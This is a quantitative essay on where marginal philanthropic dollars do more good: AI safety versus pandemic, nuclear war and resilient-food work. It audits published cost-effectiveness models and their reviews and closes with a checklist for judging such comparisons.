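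Other replies accept that famine probably wouldn't kill everyone. One commenter argues that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO could leave China dominating the world just as somebody builds very powerful AI, which would make a permanent dictatorship more likely. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance of extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons alone at well below 0.1%, but thinks nuclear weapons, bioweapons and drone swarms might together kill the survivors. This commenter judges nuclear projects mainly by the deaths and disruption they would prevent.

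Grilo is wary of shifting the argument from famine to politics. He sees a pattern in which people start with a well-understood danger, find on closer study that it is small, and fall back on one that nobody can measure. He also points out that other catastrophes have knock-on effects. His famine model makes extinction by starvation look very unlikely, but Ord's estimate also covers a collapse without recovery.

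If AI risk is 0.001% a year, as Grilo guesses, the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is about 1.7 million. With a spending ratio of 60, the next dollar would be worth as much in nuclear work only if returns diminished with a steepness of 3.5. The evidence on research doesn't suggest a steepness near that, so a donor who accepts Grilo's figure can favor AI safety without further analysis, unless they value nuclear work for other reasons.

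### The two comparisons

The tables below use a narrow count of spending, which covers philanthropy aimed at catastrophe, and a wide count, which adds governments and companies. The spending ratio for AI against pandemics is 45 on the narrow count and 0.03 on the wide one, and the ratio for AI against nuclear war is 60 on the narrow count and 1 on the wide one. I also use a low and a high published estimate of each risk ratio, which are 3 and 40 for pandemics and 5 and 100 for nuclear war.

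AI safety's advantage is the risk ratio divided by the spending ratio raised to the power η. In the increasing-returns row, η is −0.5. In the critical-mass row, AI safety has logarithmic returns, and the other field has spent a fifth of the median threshold. There is a two-thirds chance that the threshold is within a factor of 1.65 of that median.

The comparison starts with the narrow count, logarithmic returns and the low risk ratio. Under these assumptions, the next dollar is worth more on the other risk. Bold marks every cell where it is worth more on AI safety instead.

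| AI against pandemics | Narrow count, risk ratio 3 | Narrow count, risk ratio 40 | Wide count, risk ratio 3 | Wide count, risk ratio 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | **AI, 20 to 1** | **AI, 270 to 1** | Pandemics, 1.9 to 1 | **AI, 7 to 1** |
| η = 0.5 | Pandemics, 2.2 to 1 | **AI, 6 to 1** | **AI, 17 to 1** | **AI, 230 to 1** |
| η = 1 | Pandemics, 15 to 1 | Pandemics, 1.1 to 1 | **AI, 98 to 1** | **AI, 1,300 to 1** |
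| η = 2 | Pandemics, 680 to 1 | Pandemics, 51 to 1 | **AI, 3,200 to 1** | **AI, 42,000 to 1** |
| Critical mass | **AI, 2.2 to 1** | **AI, 29 to 1** | **AI, 3,100 to 1** | **AI, 42,000 to 1** |

| AI against nuclear war | Narrow count, risk ratio 5 | Narrow count, risk ratio 100 | Wide count, risk ratio 5 | Wide count, risk ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | **AI, 39 to 1** | **AI, 770 to 1** | **AI, 5 to 1** | **AI, 100 to 1** |
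| η = 0.5 | Nuclear, 1.5 to 1 | **AI, 13 to 1** | **AI, 5 to 1** | **AI, 100 to 1** |
| η = 1 | Nuclear, 12 to 1 | **AI, 1.7 to 1** | **AI, 5 to 1** | **AI, 100 to 1** |
| η = 2 | Nuclear, 720 to 1 | Nuclear, 36 to 1 | **AI, 5 to 1** | **AI, 100 to 1** |
| Critical mass | **AI, 2.7 to 1** | **AI, 54 to 1** | **AI, 160 to 1** | **AI, 3,200 to 1** |

Changing which spending is counted changes the answer more reliably than changing anything else in the tables. On the wide count, the next dollar is worth more in AI safety in 19 of the 20 cells. Governments spend so much on biosecurity that AI safety is the smaller field on this count, so a steeper curve now favours AI safety. The one exception is a cell with increasing returns, which favour the larger field.

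With logarithmic returns and the low risk ratios, nuclear work keeps its lead until a dollar of government or company spending replaces about 9 cents of philanthropic work. Pandemic work loses its lead at only 0.4 cents because government biosecurity budgets are so large. Most of that money goes to ordinary disease, and some of it may do nothing against an engineered pathogen, but 0.4 cents per dollar is still easy to reach.

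The intermediate counts also favour AI safety. With all biosecurity philanthropy included (a spending ratio of 1.8), AI safety leads even at a risk ratio of 3 unless η is above 1.87. With past spending included, the nuclear spending ratio is about 3.7, which is below even the low risk ratio of 5.

On the narrow count, the answer depends on the steepness, η. The break-even η for pandemics is 0.29 at the low risk ratio and 0.97 at the high one. For nuclear war, it is between 0.39 and 1.12. Measured values for research run from about 0.2 to 1, which covers most of both ranges. A donor who uses the narrow count and trusts the low risk ratios should probably fund work on pandemics or nuclear war over AI safety, but this may not hold if the smaller field is below its critical mass.

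### Combining uncertain inputs

Instead of changing one input at a time, a donor can put a range on each and combine them. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a subtraction:

ln(AI's advantage) = ln(risk ratio) − η × ln(spending ratio).

A positive result favours AI safety. An error in η changes the result more when the spending gap is large, because the formula multiplies η by ln(spending ratio). At a spending ratio of 50, that logarithm is 3.9, so an error of one standard deviation (0.3) in η shifts the result by 1.2 on the log scale, or a factor of about 3. The same error shifts it by a factor of only 1.5 at a ratio of 3.7, and has no effect at a ratio of 1.

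For nuclear war on the narrow count, we can assume a two-thirds chance that the risk ratio lies between 5 and 100, with a central value of 22, and an η of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The central estimate is then ln 22 − 0.8 × ln 60, or about −0.17, which puts nuclear work ahead by 1.2 to 1. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their variances.

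| Input | Two-thirds range | Standard deviation on the log scale | Factor by which it moves the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 5 to 100 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| Steepness η | 0.5 to 1.1 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Spending ratio, narrow count | 40 to 90 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| All three | | 1.97 | 7 |

Multiplying the three factors, which gives about 21, would be right only if all the errors pointed the same way. The combined range runs from about 8 to 1 in favor of nuclear work to 6 to 1 in favor of AI safety, and there is a 47% chance that the next dollar is worth more in AI safety. The same calculation for pandemics, with a risk ratio between 3 and 40, puts pandemic work ahead by 1.9 to 1, give or take a factor of 6, and gives AI safety a 36% chance of being the better choice.

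These sums also show which inputs are most worth researching. In the nuclear case, halving the uncertainty in the risk ratio narrows the overall uncertainty factor from 7 to about 4.4, while halving the uncertainty in η narrows it to 5.2. Knowing the exact spending ratio under the narrow count would hardly change it. But the spending row covers only errors within one count. Switching to the wide count shifts the central estimate 26-fold towards AI safety, so it is better to run each count separately than to use one range for both.

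### Averaging over returns curves

A donor can't decide where to give just from a 47% chance that AI safety is the better choice, because that probability ignores how much better or worse each choice might be. Averaging the advantage doesn't solve this when neither field's value is known, because it can make either field look better, as it did when η was equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.

An example with two equally likely returns curves shows what goes wrong. The values are percentage points of risk removed by the next $1 million.

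| | AI safety | Other risk | Other ÷ AI | AI ÷ other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Second curve | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Average | 0.0105 | 0.0035 | 2.55 | 5.1 |

Averaging the ratios favours whichever field is in the numerator, while averaging the values favours AI safety by 3 to 1. Choosing AI safety forgoes 0.004 points if the first curve is right, and choosing the other risk forgoes 0.018 points if the second is right. Ratios leave out these amounts, which a donor needs in order to maximise the expected reduction in risk. Such a donor should therefore average each field's marginal value over the curves before comparing the fields.

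The same reasoning applies to the size of a risk. A donor who thinks the surveyed AI researchers are all equally likely to be right should use their mean of 16.2%, which is more than three times their median of 5%. For biochemical accidents, Samotsvety combined forecasts of 10%, 2% and 0.8% with a geometric mean and got 2.6%, while the ordinary average is 4.3%. A geometric mean is useful for keeping one extreme forecast from dominating, but a donor who thinks that forecast might be right shouldn't lower the combined estimate so much.

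A small field that might be below its critical mass often still has the higher expected value when we average over the possible returns curves. Suppose the next dollar is worth five times as much on the other risk as on AI if returns are logarithmic, and nothing there otherwise. If a dollar spent on AI is worth 1 in every case, a dollar spent on the other risk is worth 5 × p on average, where p is the credence in the logarithmic curve. The other risk is therefore the better choice whenever p is more than 20%. In general, the credence has to exceed 1 divided by the other risk's lead under logarithmic returns. For pandemic work, which leads by 15 to 1 at a risk ratio of 3, that threshold is about 7%. For nuclear work, which leads by 12 to 1, it is about 8%. At a risk ratio of 40, pandemic work leads by so little that the threshold rises to 89%.

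This rule is generous to the small field because it holds AI's value fixed. If returns turn out to be increasing, AI's next dollar may also be worth more than on a logarithmic curve. Say it is worth m times as much whenever the logarithmic curve is wrong. The other risk then needs a credence above

m ÷ (lead − 1 + m).

Setting m = 4 raises the required credence from 20% to 50% when the lead is 5, and from 8% to 27% when the lead is 12.

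Extreme curves need a plausibility check before they go into an average. A 5% credence in η = 2, with nuclear work ahead by 720 to 1, would contribute 36 times the value of AI's next dollar and outweigh every other possibility. But if doubling AI safety spending would remove 10% of AI risk, the next $1 million removes about 0.008% of it. With η = 2 and a spending ratio of 60, the curve is 3,600 times as steep at nuclear philanthropy's level of spending, so the next $1 million there would remove 29% of all nuclear risk. Nobody working on nuclear policy believes that, so the curve can't be that steep all the way down to $30 million.

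A donor can avoid much of this extrapolation by taking a real project in each field and directly estimating what share of the risk it would remove at current spending. The curve is then needed only for projects without such an estimate. These estimates are rough, but they don't make one field's value depend on a guess about the other's.

### Unequal tractability and different payoff periods

So far the comparison has assumed that the same total spending would remove the same share of either risk, and that work in both fields matters for the same years. Each assumption can be relaxed with one more factor:

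AI's advantage = risk ratio × tractability factor × timing factor ÷ (spending ratio)^η.

The tractability factor compares what the two kinds of work would achieve *at equal spending*. If it is 3 in AI's favour, nuclear work's lead of 12 to 1 at the low risk ratio shrinks to 4 to 1, and its lead of 1.5 to 1 with η = 0.5 disappears. Uncertainty about this factor goes into the sum of squares like any other. If the estimate could be three times too high or too low, the overall range in the nuclear example widens from a factor of 7 to a factor of 9 or 10.

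A donor may instead know what doubling current spending would achieve in each field. Those estimates already measure tractability at current spending, so the donor should divide by the plain spending ratio and leave out η. Suppose doubling AI safety's $1,800 million would remove 5% of AI risk, while doubling nuclear philanthropy's $30 million would remove 2% of nuclear risk. With a risk ratio of 100, AI's advantage is 100 × 2.5 ÷ 60, or about 4 to 1. Also applying an η of 0.5 would count the shape of the curve twice and give 32 to 1.

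The comparison needs the timing factor because a risk estimate covers a fixed period, such as the years to 2100, and a grant affects only part of it. That part begins when the work starts to make a difference and ends when the work becomes obsolete or people forget it. Multiplying each risk by the share of it that falls in those years gives the risk that the grant can affect.

The experts surveyed in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid, at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Work that affects the risk from 2031 to 2050 can therefore address 4 of those 10 percentage points, or 40%. For nuclear catastrophes, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, so 33% of the nuclear risk falls in the same twenty years. These catastrophes fall short of extinction, but if the extinction risks are spread over time in the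 same way, the timing factor is 1.2 in AI's favour, which is too small to matter.

The timing correction can be much larger if the two kinds of work last for different lengths of time. If the nuclear grant pays for policy advice that stops mattering after 2030, it can affect only the roughly 6% of the century's nuclear risk that falls between 2027 and 2030. If the AI safety research is useful from 2031 to 2050, the timing factor is more than 6, and nuclear work's lead drops from 12:1 to below 2:1. The correction would instead favor nuclear work if the grant led to a treaty that lasted fifty years, or if the safety methods stopped working on the next generation of AI models.

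The comparison also depends on when donors expect AI to become dangerous. Some expect that by 2040 AI will either have caused a catastrophe or have changed the world so much that today's nuclear danger is over. They should count nuclear risk only until 2040, which is about 19% of the risk to 2100 if it is spread evenly. If they still count all of the AI risk, nuclear work's lead falls from a factor of 12 to about 2.3.

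Estimates from different people also have to cover the same period. Hubinger's estimate of AI risk, more than 10%, covers a decade, while the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war covers the period to 2100, or about 0.0095% per decade. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is therefore more than 1,000 over the next ten years. Over the period to 2100 it is at least 135, since AI risk by 2100 can't be lower than AI risk in the next decade. With logarithmic returns and a spending ratio of 60, AI safety leads by at least 17 to 1 using the ten-year ratio and 2.3 to 1 using the ratio to 2100. The ten-year ratio suits comparing projects that will matter only in the next ten years, and the ratio to 2100 is closer for nuclear work whose effects last the century.

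## Auditing published comparisons

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block the sun for years, and by one estimate about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would then starve. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with preparing for this through resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria fed on natural gas. The paper concludes that the next dollar does far more good in resilient foods than in AI safety. Its inputs are published, so readers can rebuild the comparison and see which assumptions produce that result.

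### Two versions of one model

The paper measures both kinds of work by the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar saves. It gives each uncertain input a range. A computer then draws a number from every range, calculates the value of a dollar in each field, and repeats this 32,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation). A confidence of 84% means that a dollar spent on foods saves more than a dollar spent on AI safety in 84% of the draws.

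The model has two sets of inputs. Denkenberger based the first partly on a survey sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. Four replies came from affiliates of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which ran the survey and works on resilient foods. Anders Sandberg, another author, supplied the second set by himself.

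| Mean input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80m | $40m |
| Years for which the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a sudden 10% fall in food output, per year | 3% | 0.9% |
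| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 30% | 30% |

Each ratio in the next table is the average value of a dollar spent on foods divided by the average value of a dollar spent on AI safety, with the confidence in brackets.

| Dollar spent on foods | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
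| Average over the whole programme | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
| 100-millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) |

Some copies of the paper still carry an older abstract, which gives 86% and 95% for the 100-millionth dollar.

### Rebuilding the AI side

The paper's AI model is adapted from work by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and by the Oxford Prioritisation Project. Its five steps can be followed using the mean of each input.

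1. Total existential risk over the next century is 16%, and AI accounts for 26% of it, or about 4.2%. A direct estimate of AI risk gives 8%. The authors put two-thirds of the weight on the first figure and one-third on the second, which makes AI risk about 5.5%.
2. By the time dangerous AI arrives, 500 people will be working on safety. Doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes.
3. Returns are logarithmic, so the first researcher added is worth more than the average one in that doubling, by a factor of 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.4.
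4. A researcher who joins now attracts others, so that the field eventually gains 2.3 people.
5. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

The value of a dollar is then

5.5% × 3% × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ (500 × $6 million) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²

of humanity's future. Put another way, $1 million removes about 0.00018 percentage points of risk. The denominator is $3 billion, which is also the level of AI safety spending at which the authors make the comparison.

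The fourth step overstates the value of a dollar spent on AI safety, as the authors acknowledge, because it leaves out the cost of paying the extra 1.3 researchers. Including that cost would cut the value by more than half.

The second step works the other way. On a log-uniform view of difficulty, a gain of only 3% per doubling could mean either that the cost of solving the problem is uncertain over ten orders of magnitude, or that it is uncertain over three and the problem has a 30% chance of being solvable at all. Neither view is absurd, but a donor who thinks AI safety is an ordinary hard research problem should use a figure nearer 10%.

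If we take the published sixfold ratio at face value, changing two assumptions about AI cancels it. Raising AI risk from 5.5% to Ord's 10% makes the next dollar for AI safety 1.8 times as valuable, and raising the effect of a doubling from 3% to 10% makes it 3.3 times as valuable, for a combined factor of 6. For money spent now, the same changes would still leave foods ahead by about 66 to 1, so the larger lead needs a different explanation.

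### Where the lead comes from

The food half of the comparison can be recalculated in the same way. In the survey version, a 0.6% annual chance of nuclear war over 20 years and a loss of 42% of humanity's potential in each war give an expected loss of about 5 percentage points. The milder food shortages add another 7.8 points. Preparation costing roughly $100 million prevents 30% of the total, or about 3.9 points.

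The expected loss from food catastrophes is therefore 12.8% over 20 years, more than twice the loss from AI over a century. Denkenberger and colleagues nevertheless describe AI as the more important risk. Their survey version doesn't support this, but their expert version does, because its expected loss from food catastrophes is only 2.6% over 75 years.

The two sides of the survey version are also hard to reconcile. The AI side puts the total for all existential risks at 16% over a century, and the food side's figure for 20 years is most of that. The gap may be partly a matter of definition, since the food side counts partial losses of potential and existential risk usually means a total or near-total loss. But in that case the AI side leaves out any partial losses AI might cause.

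More than half of the survey version's benefit comes from the milder shortages. The respondents thought a sudden 10% fall in food output would reduce humanity's potential by 13% on average, perhaps by setting off a nuclear war. Sandberg put the loss at 0.03%, more than 400 times lower. The agreement between the two versions is less reassuring than it looks because they differ so much on an input that supplies most of the survey version's benefit.

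Ord's estimates are a useful check because the paper cites Ord in support of its figure for total existential risk. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century, or about 0.02% over 20 years if spread evenly. If $100 million of preparation prevents 30% of that, and the milder shortages are left out, $1 million removes 0.00006 percentage points on average. With AI risk at Ord's 10%, $1 million spent on AI safety removes 0.00032 points, about five times as much. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar would still reduce risk more if spent on foods, by about 4 to 1, so on Ord's figures the answer depends on the returns curve.

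The paper's own inputs give foods a larger lead over AI safety than it reports. Multiplying the means makes the average dollar about 220 times as valuable in foods as in AI safety in the survey version, and about 75 times in the expert version. The published ratios are 20 and 10. Those ratios are possible only if the average across draws for AI safety is more than 10⁻¹¹ per dollar. That is above the paper's 95th percentile for AI safety, so a few extreme draws must supply most of the average.

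One possible source is the size of the AI safety field, which the paper models as a normal distribution whose middle 90% runs from 90 to 1,000 people. Unless the distribution is cut off, about 2% of the draws would contain fewer than zero researchers. Others would contain almost none, which would make each additional researcher enormously valuable. The paper warns that the ratios are sensitive to the spread of the inputs and treats the confidence figures as more reliable.

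### The first million dollars

The survey asked what "around $100 million" of work would achieve, but didn't ask about the next $1 million. To estimate the next dollar's value from the average, Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns and estimate that spending so far on resilient foods for catastrophes totals less than $1 million, mostly in volunteer time. On that curve, the next dollar is worth about 20 times the average dollar, which raises the ratio from 20 to 400.

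The table keeps the average ratio at 20 and changes only the curve or the amount already spent.

| Assumption about returns | Lead of the next dollar for foods | Lead of the 100-millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic from $1m (published) | 400 | 6 |
| Logarithmic with S₀ of $10m | 80 | 8 |
| Logarithmic, with $30m already spent | 45 | 10 |
| Straight line | 20 | 20 |
| Known threshold at $100m | none | the whole benefit |

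S₀ is again the level of spending at which the next dollar achieves half as much as the first. The $30 million row reflects the authors' choice to leave commercial development of mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria out of the figure for the next dollar. They say this development could easily have saved tens of millions of dollars of preparation, but they exclude it because they think some very cheap and valuable steps remain, such as planning how to tell national leaders about resilient foods once a catastrophe has begun.

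That is a good argument for steep early returns, and the survey gives it some support. The respondents thought that ALLFED's work had already prevented about 4% of the loss from a nuclear war. If they were right, the first $1 million achieved about 13 times as much as an average later million would. But half of the respondents were affiliated with ALLFED.

Sandberg thought that the work so far had prevented 0.4% of the loss and that another $40 million would prevent 20%, or 0.5% per million. If people have spent close to $1 million so far, his estimates imply roughly constant returns. The tenfold advantage of money now over the average dollar in the expert version therefore comes from the logarithmic curve, and his estimates don't support it.

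A logarithmic curve can also hide a large error in the cost. If the programme in the survey version cost $1,000 million instead of $100 million, the average ratio would fall from 20 to 2. The ratio for the next dollar would fall only from 400 to about 270, because much of the benefit under this curve would still come from the first few million dollars.

The paper tested the robustness of its result by setting inputs to their pessimistic ends, one after another, until AI safety became the better use of money now. This took three inputs in the survey version and five in the expert version, all on the food side. The test didn't vary the AI inputs or the shape of the curve, so it can't show whether the result depends on either.

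### Bringing the AI figures up to date

In 2022 the authors put funding for AI safety at about $10 million a year. At that rate, reaching the $3 billion in their model would have taken 300 years, although they noted that donors had already pledged more than $1 billion. Philanthropists now expect to spend $1.8 billion in 2026, which would bring the total to about $2.8 billion. The authors also used the $10 million figure to argue that foods should receive more money than AI safety in the near term, so that argument needs a new basis.

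The model's assumption of a 500-person field is also out of date. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, and three more years of growth at the recent rate of 40% a year would bring that to about 3,000. With logarithmic returns, a larger field lowers the value of the next researcher, which strengthens the case for foods.

A higher estimate of AI risk would also favor AI safety, as would a shorter estimate of how long preparation for a food crisis stays useful. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that advanced AI would cut this period short, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a crisis. A donor who expects such AI in ten years should therefore count only ten years of benefit from resilient foods, instead of the 20 or 75 in the model.

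The table applies these changes one after another to the published ratios for the 100-millionth dollar, with the annual chance of each catastrophe unchanged.

| Change | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Foods, by 6 to 1 | Foods, by 4 to 1 |
| AI safety field of 1,100 people | Foods, by 13 to 1 | Foods, by 9 to 1 |
| AI risk of 10% | Foods, by 7 to 1 | Foods, by 5 to 1 |
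| Ten years of benefit from foods | Foods, by 3.6 to 1 | AI safety, by 1.5 to 1 |
| AI safety field of 3,000 instead of 1,100 | Foods, by 10 to 1 | Foods, by 1.8 to 1 |

Counting money instead of people changes the answer more. If donors put $39 billion into AI safety by 2035, instead of the model's $3 billion, the next dollar there is worth a thirteenth as much. The published lead over AI safety grows from 6 to 1 to 78 to 1 before any of the other changes are applied.

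The food figures also need updating. If people have now spent $10 million on resilient foods instead of $1 million, the next dollar's advantage falls from 400-fold to 40-fold on a logarithmic curve.

Even with current figures, the comparison is between the whole field of AI safety and one project, preparing for the effects of nuclear war. It leaves out the billions of dollars a year already spent on preventing nuclear war, which is legitimate because the calculated benefit comes only from preparation. But the fair comparison is then with an unusually neglected project within AI safety, not with the average safety researcher.

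### What the reviewers criticised

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, summarized in Taylor (2023), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Alex Bates, who works on cost-effectiveness analysis, wrote the most critical review and gave the paper an overall score of 40 out of 100. Anca Hanea, who studies decisions under uncertainty, gave it 80, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65. Hanea and Janzwood both said that parts of the paper lay outside their expertise.

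Bates's main objection was that the paper compares foods with AI safety but never compares either with doing nothing. A mediocre case for foods could therefore look excellent because the case for AI safety was poor, and the ratio alone wouldn't show whether this had happened. If both kinds of work did harm, the better of the two would still be a bad use of money.

The authors replied that they had chosen AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted to attract money to foods without taking it from AI safety. They added that they could have used a published estimate for the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, but that the estimate wasn't available when they wrote the paper. That estimate is 0.05 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk per $1 billion. Their own figure for foods is about 500 basis points per $1 billion,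 or 10,000 times as much.

This reply answers the objection but also raises a doubt about the whole model. At the mean inputs, the AI side is about 18 basis points per $1 billion, which is itself about 350 times Open Philanthropy's figure. Either the foundation was missing enormous opportunities in both fields, or the model overestimates the returns in both. The overestimates would cancel out of the ratio only if they were by the same factor.

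Bates also questioned the logarithmic curve. The survey question seemed to describe a single invention, bought for about $86 million. If so, the money achieves nothing until the full amount is spent, and it makes no sense to ask about the value of the next dollar. The authors answered that the programme consists of separate research, planning and pilot projects, and that some early research is cheap and makes the rest more likely to succeed. Their example was the recent progress in identifying the most promising foods. If the work does divide this way, a threshold at $100 million is too pessimistic. But the reply doesn't establish that returns are logarithmic, since it is equally consistent with the straight line in the table above.

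The strongest criticism was of the cost estimate. Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The figure seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying the raw materials, and to assume that distribution networks would survive the war. The authors agreed that their estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that it covers only work done before a disaster, and argued that producing resilient foods afterwards would cost less than people would otherwise pay for scarce stored food.

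In the milder shortages, the authors expect ordinary food to become too expensive for poor people, who would buy resilient foods instead. Bates pointed out that anyone who could produce such foods cheaply could then make a lot of money. Companies might therefore develop them without donors' help, in which case a donation would add little. This objection applies to more than half of the total benefit in the survey version.

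The reviewers also looked at who had supplied the numbers. Bates described the expert version as another survey with a single respondent, who was also an author, and suggested rerunning the first version without the authors and other ALLFED researchers. The authors didn't report a rerun, but replied that Sandberg hadn't seen the inputs to the survey version, which removes the most direct way for one version to influence the other.

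Three of the four authors are associated with ALLFED, which could gain if donors followed the paper's advice. Janzwood, who disclosed that Sandberg was a friend and former colleague, thought such self-advocacy was common and hard to avoid, since people who know a subject well often work on it. The authors disclosed their ties and noted that two of them had also published on AI safety. They acknowledge in the paper that ALLFED members probably overestimate both the harm from nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods. Donors can't correct for that by reading the disclosure, but they can use estimates from people with nothing to gain.

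Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to foods based on this paper alone, and the rebuilt figures support this. Foods keep their lead under several large changes to the inputs, so the figures don't show that foods are a poor investment. But the size of the lead depends mainly on how much permanent damage a food crisis would do, and the evidence for that is eight survey replies and one expert's judgement.

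### When industry fails

The same four authors had already applied the method to another disaster, the loss of electricity over a large area. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers outages caused by a solar storm, a cyberattack or a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The proposed programme would pay for a backup radio network, tested instructions for farming and transport without machines, and government plans. It costs about $30 million in the version of the model that draws on a poll at an effective altruism conference, and $50 million in the version that again uses Sandberg's inputs. The AI side of the model is nearly the same as in the later paper.

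| Dollar spent on preparation | Poll version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 5,000 (over 99%) | 20 (99%) |
| Average over the whole programme | 100 (95%) | 0.2 (76%) |
| Last dollar | 20 (88%) | 0.05 (50%) |

In the expert version, the average dollar has a 76% chance of beating AI safety, but its expected value is only a fifth as large. The estimates for AI safety vary more widely, so it usually does somewhat worse and occasionally does far better. A donor who looked only at the 76% figure would fund the option with the lower expected value.

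The returns curve matters even more here than in the study of foods. People had spent less than $100,000 on this kind of preparation, so logarithmic returns make the next dollar worth many times the average one. In the expert version, AI safety leads by 5 to 1 if returns are linear. On the repaired logarithmic curve, preparation leads by only about 2.4 to 1 with S₀ at $1 million, and AI safety leads by 1.8 to 1 with S₀ at $10 million. The radio network alone would cost about $5 million, so a value of S₀ in that range is easy to defend.

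ALLFED's summary of the paper gives a 50% to 88% probability that spending an average of $40 million on preparation beats AI safety. In the paper's results, those percentages apply to the last dollar, and the figures for average spending are 76% and 95%. The summary therefore understates the paper's case for preparation. Readers should check whether any such percentage describes the last dollar or average spending.

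The paper doesn't propose that preparation replace AI safety. A draft posted online states that AI safety is more important and that more total money should go to it. This is consistent with the paper's result, which is about the priority for the next dollar, not overall priority.

### How Rethink Priorities handles returns

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built two models that compare existential risk with global health and animal welfare. The first, described in *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, dates from 2023 and has no returns curve. Users enter the effect of money at the current margin, including the chance that a project does nothing or backfires. The model therefore needs no figure for total spending, but users must account for crowding themselves when they estimate what the next dollar achieves.

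The usual unit for that estimate is basis points of risk removed per $1 billion. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that researchers in surveys typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10. The foods model's figure for AI is about 18, which is above that range.

Accounting for possible harm can greatly shrink such an estimate. In one scenario that Clatterbuck describes, a project has a 20% chance of making any difference, and if it does, a 55% chance that the difference is good. If harm and benefit were equally large, the expected net benefit would be only 2% of what a success achieves, though the scenario itself makes the harm smaller. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that both kinds of work help on balance, and allow only for a small loss if having a backup food plan makes countries less careful about nuclear war.

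Rethink Priorities launched the second model in 2026 to divide donations among charitable funds. According to its *Methodology*, the model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, giving each $2 million to whichever funds look best at that point. Every fund has a diminishing-returns factor, which lowers the value of its next dollar as the fund receives more. Rethink Priorities bases these curves on its own assessments and on the views of outside experts and fund managers.

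This avoids the largest extrapolation in the ALLFED studies. The value of the next dollar is based on what a fund would do with it now, and the curve only has to cover the next $200 million, so nobody has to guess what the first dollar in a field achieved. But fund managers have an interest in reporting that they could use more money well. The model also can't represent a critical mass, because Rethink Priorities assumes that effectiveness always falls as funding grows. If a programme needed $50 million to achieve anything, its first $2 million would look worthless and the model would never fund it.

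Rethink Priorities acknowledges two other weaknesses. It has no settled way to divide total extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and small changes to the shares can shift much of the budget. It also can't model how other funders will respond to a gift. The organisation has received grants from Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, both large funders of AI safety, and says it assesses funds independently and has no part in those funders' grant decisions.

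| Study | Spending it counts | Returns curve |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, 2022 | Under $1m for foods, $3bn for AI safety | Logarithmic in both fields |
| Loss of industry, 2021 | Under $100,000 for preparation, $3bn for AI safety | Logarithmic in both fields |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | None | None: users enter the value of money at the current margin |
| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Money allocated by the model, in steps of $2m | Diminishing, with a separate factor for each fund |

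### A checklist for judging a comparison

1. Multiply out the expected loss from each risk over the same number of years. If one side of the study implies a more dangerous world than the other side allows, correct that before looking at the ratio.
2. Find out which amount of spending somebody actually estimated. If the estimate covers a whole programme, recalculate the next dollar with a straight line and with a threshold.
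3. Check the date and scope of both spending figures, and whether the study compares a whole field with a single project.
4. Convert each result into basis points per $1 billion, and ask whether people who run projects in that field would believe it.
5. See whether the sensitivity test changed the inputs on both sides.
6. Compare expected values as well as the probability that one option wins, and check whether a few extreme draws produce the average.
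7. Replace the estimates of anyone who would gain from the result and run the numbers again.
8. Ask whether each option is better than doing nothing, and whether someone else would pay for it anyway.
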